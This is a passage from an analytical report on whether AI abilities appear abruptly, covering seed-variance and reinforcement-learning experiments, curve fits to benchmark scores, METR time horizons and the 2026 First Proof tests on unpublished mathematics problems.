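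Two features of Wu and Lo's method are reasons for caution. They located the take-off using the complete accuracy curve, which a real forecaster would not have. They also defined a question as hard if the smaller models did badly on it. Some questions will have landed in the hard group only because those models were unlucky, and any new model will tend to do better on them. This selection effect could explain part of the later improvement on hard questions, but not the improvement on easy ones.

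The mechanism probably matters less for research-level benchmarks. On a four-option multiple-choice test, weak models start at 25% by guessing and can fall below that. If the answer is a formula or a large number, weak models start near zero, so their scores can hardly fall enough to hide progress elsewhere.

### Repeating the training run

Most of the early comparisons relied on one model of each size, which is a serious weakness because two training runs with different random seeds can produce very different results. The seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees its training examples.

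In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

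This can mislead anyone who trains only one model per size. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next. With one run at each size, there is a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that the first fails and the second succeeds, which would look like an ability appearing abruptly. There is also a 9% chance of the reverse, which would look like an ability disappearing.

The clusters persisted under a continuous metric, so they are not an artifact of scoring. There was also a real minimum size. Single-layer models never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and two clusters appeared abruptly once the models had three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

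Zhao and colleagues found something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters. They reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, some runs stayed near zero and others reached at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around that level or higher. A version three times as large consistently did so with only 10%. The two groups of runs differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a much smaller achievement than learning the subjects.

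In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models at the point in training when an ability appeared. They used the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, with ten training runs using different random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some smaller models never did. The ability appeared at different points in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between consecutive saved copies.

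The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine what earlier text it draws on when it predicts the next token. When Baherwani and colleagues took the patterns of up to 16 attention heads from the copy just after the jump and inserted them into the copy just before it, the earlier copy gained most of the missing performance. This is the best evidence in this literature that some jumps are real changes in a model, because inserting the part that had changed produced the ability.

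A smooth loss curve is weak evidence that individual abilities improve gradually. The training loss averages over an enormous number of predictions, so many small abilities could each appear abruptly, at different times, and still add up to a smooth decline.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

If abilities appear abruptly but at a predictable point, they are much less of a problem for forecasters. Snell and colleagues tried to predict that point by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models begin to do better than chance at a higher training loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data moves the point further. Snell and colleagues measured this shift with different amounts of data and extrapolated back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The point of emergence E, expressed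 as a training loss, followed

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C,

where D is the amount of fine-tuning data and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results.

The researchers fitted the formula with saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions were close on all four tests. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the method predicted the ability using only about a quarter of the training compute at which it appeared. On the other two tests, it needed about half.

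A factor of four is useful but not large, since the two PaLM models on either side of the Word in Context jump differed in compute by a factor of eight or more. Snell and colleagues also applied their method to a difficult programming test that Meta's Llama 2 models could not do. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, but they could not check this because the largest Llama 2 had 70 billion.

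In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when very small models would learn, within individual training runs, to copy a sequence from earlier in the text. This ability depends on an internal component that attends to the previous token, and Howe used the formation of this component as a warning sign. Across 30 runs that differed only in their random seed, the ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The component formed a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order in which it formed across runs almost perfectly matched the order in which the ability appeared (a rank correlation of 0.977). Howe then applied the prediction rule to new runs without changing it. The predicted interval contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

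The training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps. Small early gains on the copying task itself had almost no correlation with timing (−0.03). This result is discouraging for forecasts based on early successes, although it concerns one skill in tiny models.

To test the internal warning sign, Howe designed another artificial language in which the component was useful for other purposes, and then blocked the copying ability from developing. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required early gains on the task. For most abilities, and certainly for doing theoretical physics, nobody knows which component to look for.

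### Jumps during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is closer to how companies now improve reasoning models. The model attempts problems many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a family of programming puzzles, in an invented language, that it initially could not solve even in 128 attempts. Ordinary pass/fail training produced no improvement. They then gave the model partial credit for each test its program passed, before switching back to pass/fail. For about 450 more steps it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The same method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never produced a complete solution.

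The amount of useful feedback helps explain such a pattern. Sun and colleagues gave the model 16 attempts at each problem. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1.6% with a success rate of 0.1%, 15% with a rate of 1%, and 81% with a rate of 10%. Early successes supply the training signal, which makes later successes more likely. This is a reason, independent of scoring, to take the weak form of the threshold claim seriously, but it applies to a benchmark only if developers train their models on similar problems.

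The range of difficulty in the training problems also affects how abruptly abilities appear. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically, for a simplified model, that closely spaced levels of difficulty should produce steady progress, while large gaps should produce long plateaus and sudden jumps. The researchers tested this with multiplication. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned 3- or 4-digit multiplication within 100 steps, but made no progress in 1,000 steps when it trained only on 5-digit numbers. When it trained on every length from 3 to 9 digits, it mastered one length after another. When it trained on only 3, 6 and 9 digits, there was a long plateau before it learned the next length, and its accuracy on 9-digit numbers stayed at zero.

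Sudden success did not carry over to much harder problems. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and its success rate on the training problems jumped to 70% at around step 200. It then solved 50–75% of slightly harder problems but fewer than 10% of the hardest. It solved almost no problems that needed a new kind of solution, such as a ball whose path repeats exactly. This bears on the strong form of the threshold claim because it is evidence that success extends to similar problems first and may not reach much harder or different ones without more training.

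### From model families to successive products

Most of these experiments hold nearly everything constant except size, seed or training method, so they provide evidence about causes. Research-level benchmarks compare successive commercial products, which may differ all at once in size, training data, reinforcement learning, time spent on a problem and tools used. When a score rises from 60% to 98% between two products, the experiments suggest several possible causes but no way to choose among them. Snell and colleagues warn that even their predictions may not transfer to models with a different design or training method.

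The tasks are also much simpler than research problems. Copying a sequence may depend on one or two internal components, while a research calculation draws on many skills. If those skills appear abruptly but at different times, the score on a large set of research problems could rise smoothly. If a model has all but one of the skills and most of the problems require the missing one, the score could jump when the model gains it. Experiments on addition or copying cannot determine which case applies to theoretical physics.

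The horizontal axis also differs. A rise in performance that takes a tenfold increase in training compute looks abrupt on a chart covering five such increases, but the number of months it takes depends on how quickly companies build larger models and improve their methods.

A developer could run a more direct test by giving the same unpublished research problems to copies saved throughout the training of one frontier model, with many attempts per problem and partial credit for correct steps. If partial credit rose smoothly while the number of complete solutions jumped, all-or-nothing scoring would be the likely cause of the jump. If both jumped between two consecutive copies, and did so again in a second training run, that would be good evidence of a jump in ability.

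## Statistical studies: the shape of benchmark scores over time

Historical scores are dated and cover the models that companies actually released, but they can't isolate a cause as a controlled experiment can. The main difficulty is that only a few models set a new best score on a given benchmark, and each had its own training method, tools and time limits.

### How to measure a rise

Analysts usually start with the running maximum, which is the best score that any model had achieved by each date, and fit curves to it. The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic,

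score(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k the steepness and t₀ the midpoint. The rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.39/k. A straight line has only a slope and a starting value, so an S-curve will nearly always pass closer to the points. To make the comparison fair, analysts use a measure such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes each extra parameter. A lower AIC is better, and a difference of less than about 2 means little.

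Another way to measure the length of the rise is to count the time between the release of the first model to score above 10% and the first to score above 90%. Suppose four models, released four months apart, score 6%, 22%, 71% and 93%. This method gives eight months. But ability could have passed the 10% level at any time in the first four months and the 90% level at any time in the last four, so the underlying rise took anywhere from 4 to 12 months. Fitting an S-curve doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the curve can have many different slopes between releases.

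Luck also inflates the running maximum. If 20 equally good models each had an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly on a 50-question test, the highest of their scores would average about 63%.

Test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers, affects all of these methods. Longer reasoning or extra attempts can raise a score without any change in the model, as GPT-5's results on FrontierMath showed. If evaluators give later models more time than earlier ones, the fitted curve becomes steeper, the measured rise takes less time, and a test for a break in the trend may detect only the date when the limits changed. Users who can now buy longer reasoning do gain something new, but finding out whether the models themselves improved suddenly requires rerunning the old ones under the new limits or comparing all of them at the same cost per problem.

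### Curves fitted to five benchmarks

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. He fitted a logistic curve, a straight line and a Gompertz curve to the scores on each of five benchmarks. A Gompertz curve is an S-curve that approaches its ceiling more slowly than it leaves its floor. MATH contains competition problems, HumanEval contains programming tasks, and GPQA Diamond is a selection of the GPQA questions.

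| Benchmark | Record scores | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none (line fits best) |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none (line fits best) |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

On MMLU and GSM8K, the three fits are too close to separate. On MATH, the straight line wins clearly. The best fit for HumanEval has a ceiling of 104%, which is impossible. GPQA Diamond is the only benchmark on which an S-curve has a large lead, and even that lead is fragile, because ordinary AIC is too lenient towards complicated curves when there are so few points. The usual correction adds 2q(q + 1)/(n − q − 1), where n is the number of points and q the number of fitted parameters, including the size of the noise. Krakauer's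 logistic has four parameters, so with the noise q is 5, and the correction adds 30. It adds only 6 for the line, which then leads by 11. (If the noise doesn't count as a parameter, the logistic keeps a lead of about 2.)

Scores can't rise in a straight line forever, since they can't exceed 100%. These fits show that seven to ten record scores are too few to determine the shape of a rise.

GPQA is the usual example of a fast rise on a scientific test. The best models went from near chance to the level of human experts in about 15 months between 2023 and 2024. That rise covers only part of the height of the S-curve, because experts score about 70% on GPQA Diamond. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and a model that knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest scores s + (1 − s)/4. A score of 70% therefore corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers.

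If "near chance" means a score of 33%, equivalent to knowing about 10% of the answers, the 15 months cover the rise from 10% to 60%. In the difficulty-spread model, a rise from 10% to 90% at the same pace would take about 25 months. If the starting score was 39%, the same rise would take almost three years. Steady improvement can produce a rise this quick. Krakauer dates the period of heavy test-time computing from September 2024, so the last part of the rise probably combines better models with longer reasoning.

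Krakauer also fitted a straight line to the scores of all models on each benchmark, not just the record scores. The average gain ranged from 9 percentage points a year on MMLU to 34 on MATH. At the MATH rate, a rise from 10% to 90% takes 28 months. The best models' scores probably rose at a different rate, because the average includes small, cheap models. Still, these figures provide no evidence that such a rise within a few months was normal before 2026.

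### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Five benchmarks are a small sample, and all five are famous. Akhtar and colleagues started with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports by AI developers, added widely cited ones, and kept those with clear rules and enough recent results. Of the 60 benchmarks in the final sample, 29 were saturated, and 14 of those had a saturation index of at least 0.9.

About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The figure for new benchmarks is the most relevant to thresholds, since many evidently saturate early. Age and the number of test questions were among the study's most consistent predictors of saturation, but the simple difference between age groups was not statistically significant.

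The relationship with test size is partly built into the formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error. Best and fifth-best scores of 95% and 92% give an index of 0.86 on a test of 400 questions but only 0.48 on one of 10,000, so the larger test counts as only moderately saturated even though the gap between the models is the same. More questions do help distinguish models, which is a good reason to write longer tests, but a lower index on a longer test is not evidence that the test takes longer to solve.

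The count of 29 also depends on how the index treats test size. The index sorts benchmarks into five saturation categories, and only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category when Akhtar and colleagues used the number of questions instead of its square root. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions.

Four private benchmarks are too few to establish Akhtar and colleagues' conclusion that private test sets do not prevent saturation. Even if keeping test sets private halved the saturation rate from 48% to 24%, a sample of four would still contain at least two saturated benchmarks about a quarter of the time. Expert-written benchmarks seemed more resistant to saturation than others of a similar age. Multilingual benchmarks appeared more resistant only because they were on average 16 months younger than English-only ones.

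The study uses one snapshot of each leaderboard, so it can't measure how fast scores rose or show whether tied models will stay tied. Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a benchmark where progress can stall and then resume after a change in how models work.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

A saturated benchmark can't show whether progress continues, so long-run trends need several benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI's index joins them through the models they have in common. If an old model and a newer one both took an easy test, and the newer one and the latest one both took a hard test, the middle model connects the two tests. The statistical model then looks for one ability C for each AI model, and one difficulty D and one slope a for each benchmark, that best reproduce all the scores through an S-curve:

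score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

(Multiple-choice tests start from the guessing rate instead of zero.)

In data up to November 2025, the ability of the best models rose by about 0.6 units a year on average, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. For the top score on a benchmark to rise from 10% to 90%, ability has to rise by 4.39/a units, where a is the benchmark's slope. At this rate, that takes 7.3/a years, which is 22 months for a slope of 4 and 11 months for a slope of 8.

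Krakauer used principal component analysis to test whether one number can represent a model's ability. This method finds the single combination of scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible. For 19 models and five benchmarks, that combination explained 90% of the variation. Part of that is due to time, because later models are better at everything. After Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, a single combination still explained 77%.

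The strong form of the threshold claim requires success on one benchmark to predict success on another beyond the general trend, and the correlations give this some support. With the trend removed, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.86, so a model that was unusually good at competition mathematics for its release date was usually also unusually good at graduate-level science. GSM8K, an easier test, was a worse predictor of GPQA Diamond scores, with a correlation of only 0.47. But the differences that remain after removing the trend must partly reflect the gap between large and small models released at the same time. And because each correlation compares scores of the same model, it doesn't show how many months separate success on an easy test from success on a hard one.

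The single number may also describe newer models less well. Among the four models released from September 2024 onward, it explained only 64% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks, though Krakauer notes that four models are too few to confirm a change.

### Testing for a break in the trend

There are two main ways to look for a break in a series. One is to fit two lines that meet at an unknown date and check whether they predict new results better than one line, as Epoch AI did in its comparison of four measures of progress. The other is a cumulative-sum test, which subtracts the overall average from each value and keeps a running total. If the average shifts partway through, the total moves away from zero and then returns, and the turning point gives the date of the shift.

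The second method can show a break where there is only a steady trend. The series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has an average of 3, so the running total of differences from the average is −2, −3, −3, −2, 0. The total turns in the middle, although the trend didn't change there. Krakauer used this test on the share of variation that one number explains, recalculated as each new model joined the data, and found a break in early 2024 with a p-value of 0.004. He warns that the test doesn't distinguish a trend from a break, and that each value in the series is calculated from nearly all the same data as the previous one. The break also concerns how evenly models improved across benchmarks, not how fast.

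Epoch AI reports that, in simulated data, its method reliably detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. However, the simulations contained a single clean change, and real releases are messier.

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the progress of Anthropic's models using the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index. Progress from October 2025 to October 2026 was about twice as fast as before, according to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) EconoTimes gives the more exact estimate in its headline, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The uncertainty is large even after a year of data, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D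 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up.

The shape of the change is also in dispute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a one-time jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived also fits quite well, if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. METR argues against a jump alone in its assessment. A steeper slope means that models will master future benchmarks faster, while much of the gain from a jump happens only once. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question from the published points.

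If models improved twice as fast, a benchmark score that once took 14 months to rise from 10% to 90% would take seven. This is real acceleration, but it can happen without a threshold in the models' abilities.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress in human working time instead of abstract units. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful human times. METR then runs the AI model six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a logistic curve of success against task length. The horizon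 is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

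Recent values have risen quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks in the set. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

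In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update for METR that included much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week.

The time needed for the horizon to double has shortened:

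| Period | Doubling time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | about 210 days | ryan_greenblatt |
| 2024 | about 185 days | ryan_greenblatt |
| 2025, to August | about 135 days | ryan_greenblatt |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days (3.6 months) | Faisal |

The first three figures come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt saw no very large jumps in 2025 despite much bigger training runs. The changes from row to row look more like a gradual speed-up than a single break, although METR changed its task set between the third row and the fourth.

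METR found similar exponential growth in domains other than software, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in one field is 100 times shorter than in software and doubles every four months, that field is about 27 months behind. A physicist therefore can't infer from a week-long horizon in software how long a calculation AI can handle.

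### Objections to the time horizon

One objection is that the human times are unreliable. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. The growth rate could still be biased if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

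Another objection concerns METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI is linear in the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve for 26 models and 228 tasks, and their version predicted held-out results better.

The most important objection concerns realism. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) derived METR-style horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index and compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. The horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap grew between June and October. METR accepts much of this objection. Its tasks are self-contained and automatically graded, and its human times represent someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than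 an experienced employee. It also found that AI does worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. Part of Naam's gap may come from converting index scores into horizons, but a growing gap is a much more serious problem than a constant one because it means the benchmark also exaggerates the rate of progress.

METR tested this weakness directly in its November update. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's index has the same limitation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index,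 met the standard expected of an employee. These results are evidence against the strong form of the threshold claim for work that requires judgment. They are weaker evidence against it for calculations with a definite answer, which are closer to what the trends measure.

### Checking extrapolations against later results

A curve that fits old data well may still predict badly, so it should be tested by fitting it to early results and checking it against later ones. The time horizon allows a simple version of this test. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours ten months later.

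At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the forecast for September 2026 would have been about 13 hours, too low by a factor of three. The faster rate that ryan_greenblatt measured in 2025 gives about 24 hours, too low by a factor of 1.7. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written soon after METR's January update, estimated growth of about tenfold a year, which gives 34 hours, too low by a factor of 1.2. The forecasts based on recent data were closer than the one based on the long-run average. The comparison is rough because METR replaced part of its task set in between. The uncertainty in the horizon of Opus 4.5 could also easily account for the smallest error.

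*METR Time Horizons* also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets, but it had not slowed by November 2026. Earlier, ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. In both cases, extrapolating the recent trend would have been more accurate than predicting a change in it.

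One new model is rarely enough to reject a trend. If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months, Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about 6.4 hours. Its measured horizon was nearly twice that, at 12 hours, but the confidence interval began at 5.3 hours, so the result was still consistent with the old trend.

These checks concern a quantity with no fixed maximum. They don't show that the timing of a particular benchmark's rise from 10% to 90% is predictable, because that timing also depends on the benchmark's difficulty and slope.

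### Why low scores reveal little about the rest of the curve

An S-curve fitted to a benchmark's first results may not reliably predict where scores will level out, even though scores do have a ceiling. The left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. METR rejects fitting S-curves to time horizons, where it sees no sign of a slowdown.

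The formula shows why. When t is far below t₀, the logistic is approximately

L · exp(−k·t₀) · exp(k·t).

The ceiling L and the midpoint t₀ appear only in the product L · exp(−k·t₀), so doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by ln(2)/k leaves the early scores almost unchanged. The table compares two such curves. Both start at 1% and initially double every two months, but one levels off at 50% and the other at 100%.

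| Month | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 6 | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 12% | 14% |
| 10 | 20% | 24% |
| 12 | 28% | 39% |
| 16 | 42% | 72% |
| 20 | 48% | 91% |

At month 6 the difference between the curves is half a percentage point. A benchmark would need about 10,000 questions to detect it reliably from one score, and FrontierMath has 338. By the time the difference is clear, the rise is well under way and a forecast is much less useful.

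Steepness is easier to estimate than the ceiling, but early scores are still consistent with a wide range of slopes. Suppose the best result on a 338-question benchmark rises from 7 correct answers to 27 in four months. The score then doubles about every two months, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% implies a rise from 10% to 90% in 13 months. But if the questions are a random sample of possible ones and the two results are independent, the 95% interval for the doubling time is about 1.3 to 5.3 months, so the rise from 10% to 90% could take anywhere from eight months to nearly three years.

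The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. If a score rises from 2% to 10% in four months, a logistic curve predicts another 10 months to reach 90%, while the bell-curve model of difficulty predicts 13. Both curves fit early scores about equally well.

Forecasters can improve their predictions by using scores from other benchmarks. A scale like Epoch AI's estimates the trend in ability from many tests, so forecasters need the first scores on a new benchmark only to estimate its difficulty. Older benchmarks with similar questions can suggest the slope, which is how steeply scores rise with ability. In a field where no similar benchmark has gone from low scores to high ones, the slope is still mostly a guess.

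## Repeated tests on unpublished problems in mathematics and physics

Most of the benchmarks behind these trends have been public for years, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Scientists can reduce that risk by collecting problems they have solved but never published, testing the models on them, and releasing everything afterwards. In 2026, mathematicians did this three times and physicists once. The problem sets are small but come from real research.

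### What secrecy prevents and what it costs

A model cannot recall an answer that has never been online, but it may recall the method. For the June 2026 round of First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed a variant of his own published theorem on paper Möbius bands. Three of the four AI systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof. One followed his paper line by line in places, including the diagram labels, without citing it. Adapting a known proof is normal in mathematics, but easier than finding a new one.

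The burden of keeping the problems secret falls first on the contributors. Suvrat Raju, who coordinated the physics test, wrote in an article that Kagan-Kans quotes that contributors either gave up a possible publication or did a small research project just for the test. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter rules for mathematicians. Contributors had to write out a complete proof and describe its novelty and difficulty before the test. They could not discuss the problem with any AI system unless the provider kept no data, and they agreed not to work for AI companies for several months.

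Each set also allows only one clean measurement. First Proof publishes its solutions after every round, and the solution to one of the 50 physics problems appeared in the literature soon after the test. A second measurement needs new problems, which may be easier or harder than the old ones.

A cheaper approach is to draw problems from recent papers. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that LemmaBench and arXivMath do this, and that their builders give the risk of contamination as a reason. Because the answers are already public, this protects a test only if the model's training ended before the paper appeared and the model cannot search the web.

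### February 2026: public models and company submissions

On February 5, the First Proof team released ten questions from its members' research. The team kept the proofs, each at most five pages long, encrypted until February 13. Anyone could try the questions in the meantime, and the team did not enforce rules or grade submissions.

The organizers tested some public models themselves. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini solved 2 of the 10 problems, according to Kolda in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. Kolda had contributed one of the two. Both systems solved it with a technique that Kolda had not used, and their answers were so alike that Kolda looked for a common source and found one, which neither system had cited.

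Companies reported much better results with systems that the public could not use. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten proofs by an internal model that was still in training. The company judged at least five of them likely to be correct, on problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. It had also believed the proof of problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's mathematics agent solved six problems (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10), according to most of the experts consulted. The experts disagreed only about problem 8. If all these judgments are right, the two companies together solved eight of the ten problems.

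The companies' scores of five or six are not directly comparable with the organizers' score of two. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, asked for clearer versions of some proofs after experts had commented, and on some problems chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI also reports that its model could solve two problems at first and at least three more as training continued over the following days. Repeated attempts alone could have raised the count, so the increase may not reflect a quick gain in ability.

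Even so, the gap between internal and public models was probably real. By June, OpenAI's public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro could solve five new problems of this kind without human help. People who judged AI by the products on sale in February were therefore a few months behind what the companies had.

### June 2026: blind refereeing

According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers learned from the February round that some AI proofs were nearly impossible to check and that they often could not tell how much a human had contributed. For the second round, they ran every test themselves, accepted only publicly available models or software that calls such models, and turned down offers to test internal ones. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) calls this round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the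 training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

Four systems received the same ten problems and had 24 hours to return a written proof of each, with no further interaction. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were university-built harnesses, programs that call a model many times, check its work and prompt it to try again.

Thirty mathematicians graded the 39 proofs without knowing which system had written them, and each proof had two or three referees. They could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. In borderline cases, referees asked themselves whether they would trust an expert to repair the error without checking the repair.

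ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on six problems. It used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its main model and consulted others from Google and Anthropic. It returned nothing on a seventh problem because OpenAI's servers kept failing. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone produced an essentially flawless proof for that problem, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all the others, so the organizers find it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed on the seventh too.

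ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) passed on the same five problems. The harness cost $4,799 to run, compared with $117 for ChatGPT. A harness from Princeton, which had technical faults, passed on one. Seven of the ten problems had a pass from at least one system, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this is a combined result, not a score of 70% for any one system.

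The way problems are screened affects how quickly scores can rise. In April, contributors tried their problems on several public models, including GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning settings, with a 30-minute limit. None solved any of the ten problems that went into the test. About a month later, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five of them. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes the Pro version as several models combined in one system. Much of this improvement may therefore come from how the company used its models rather than from any new ability in them.

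Such screening also makes later progress look more abrupt. If test builders drop every problem that today's models can solve, those models necessarily score zero, and the next generation's progress appears to start from there. The organizers dropped only two candidate problems, both because the answer followed quickly from published work, so the effect here is probably small.

### Human effort and AI success

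Several contributors recorded how long their problem had taken them, which allows a small check on whether human working time measures difficulty for AI.

| Problem | Human effort | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | two or three weeks for a strong graduate student (estimate) | 0 of 4 |
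| 5, stochastic equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

The problem that took humans the least time was also the easiest for AI, but human time did not match AI difficulty on the other problems. Two mathematicians worked seriously on problem 6 for months, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which took Larry Guth of MIT the equivalent of a few full working days. The human times are recollections and cover only six problems, so they can't refute a trend that holds on average. They do suggest that a forecast for any single research problem should not rely heavily on human hours.

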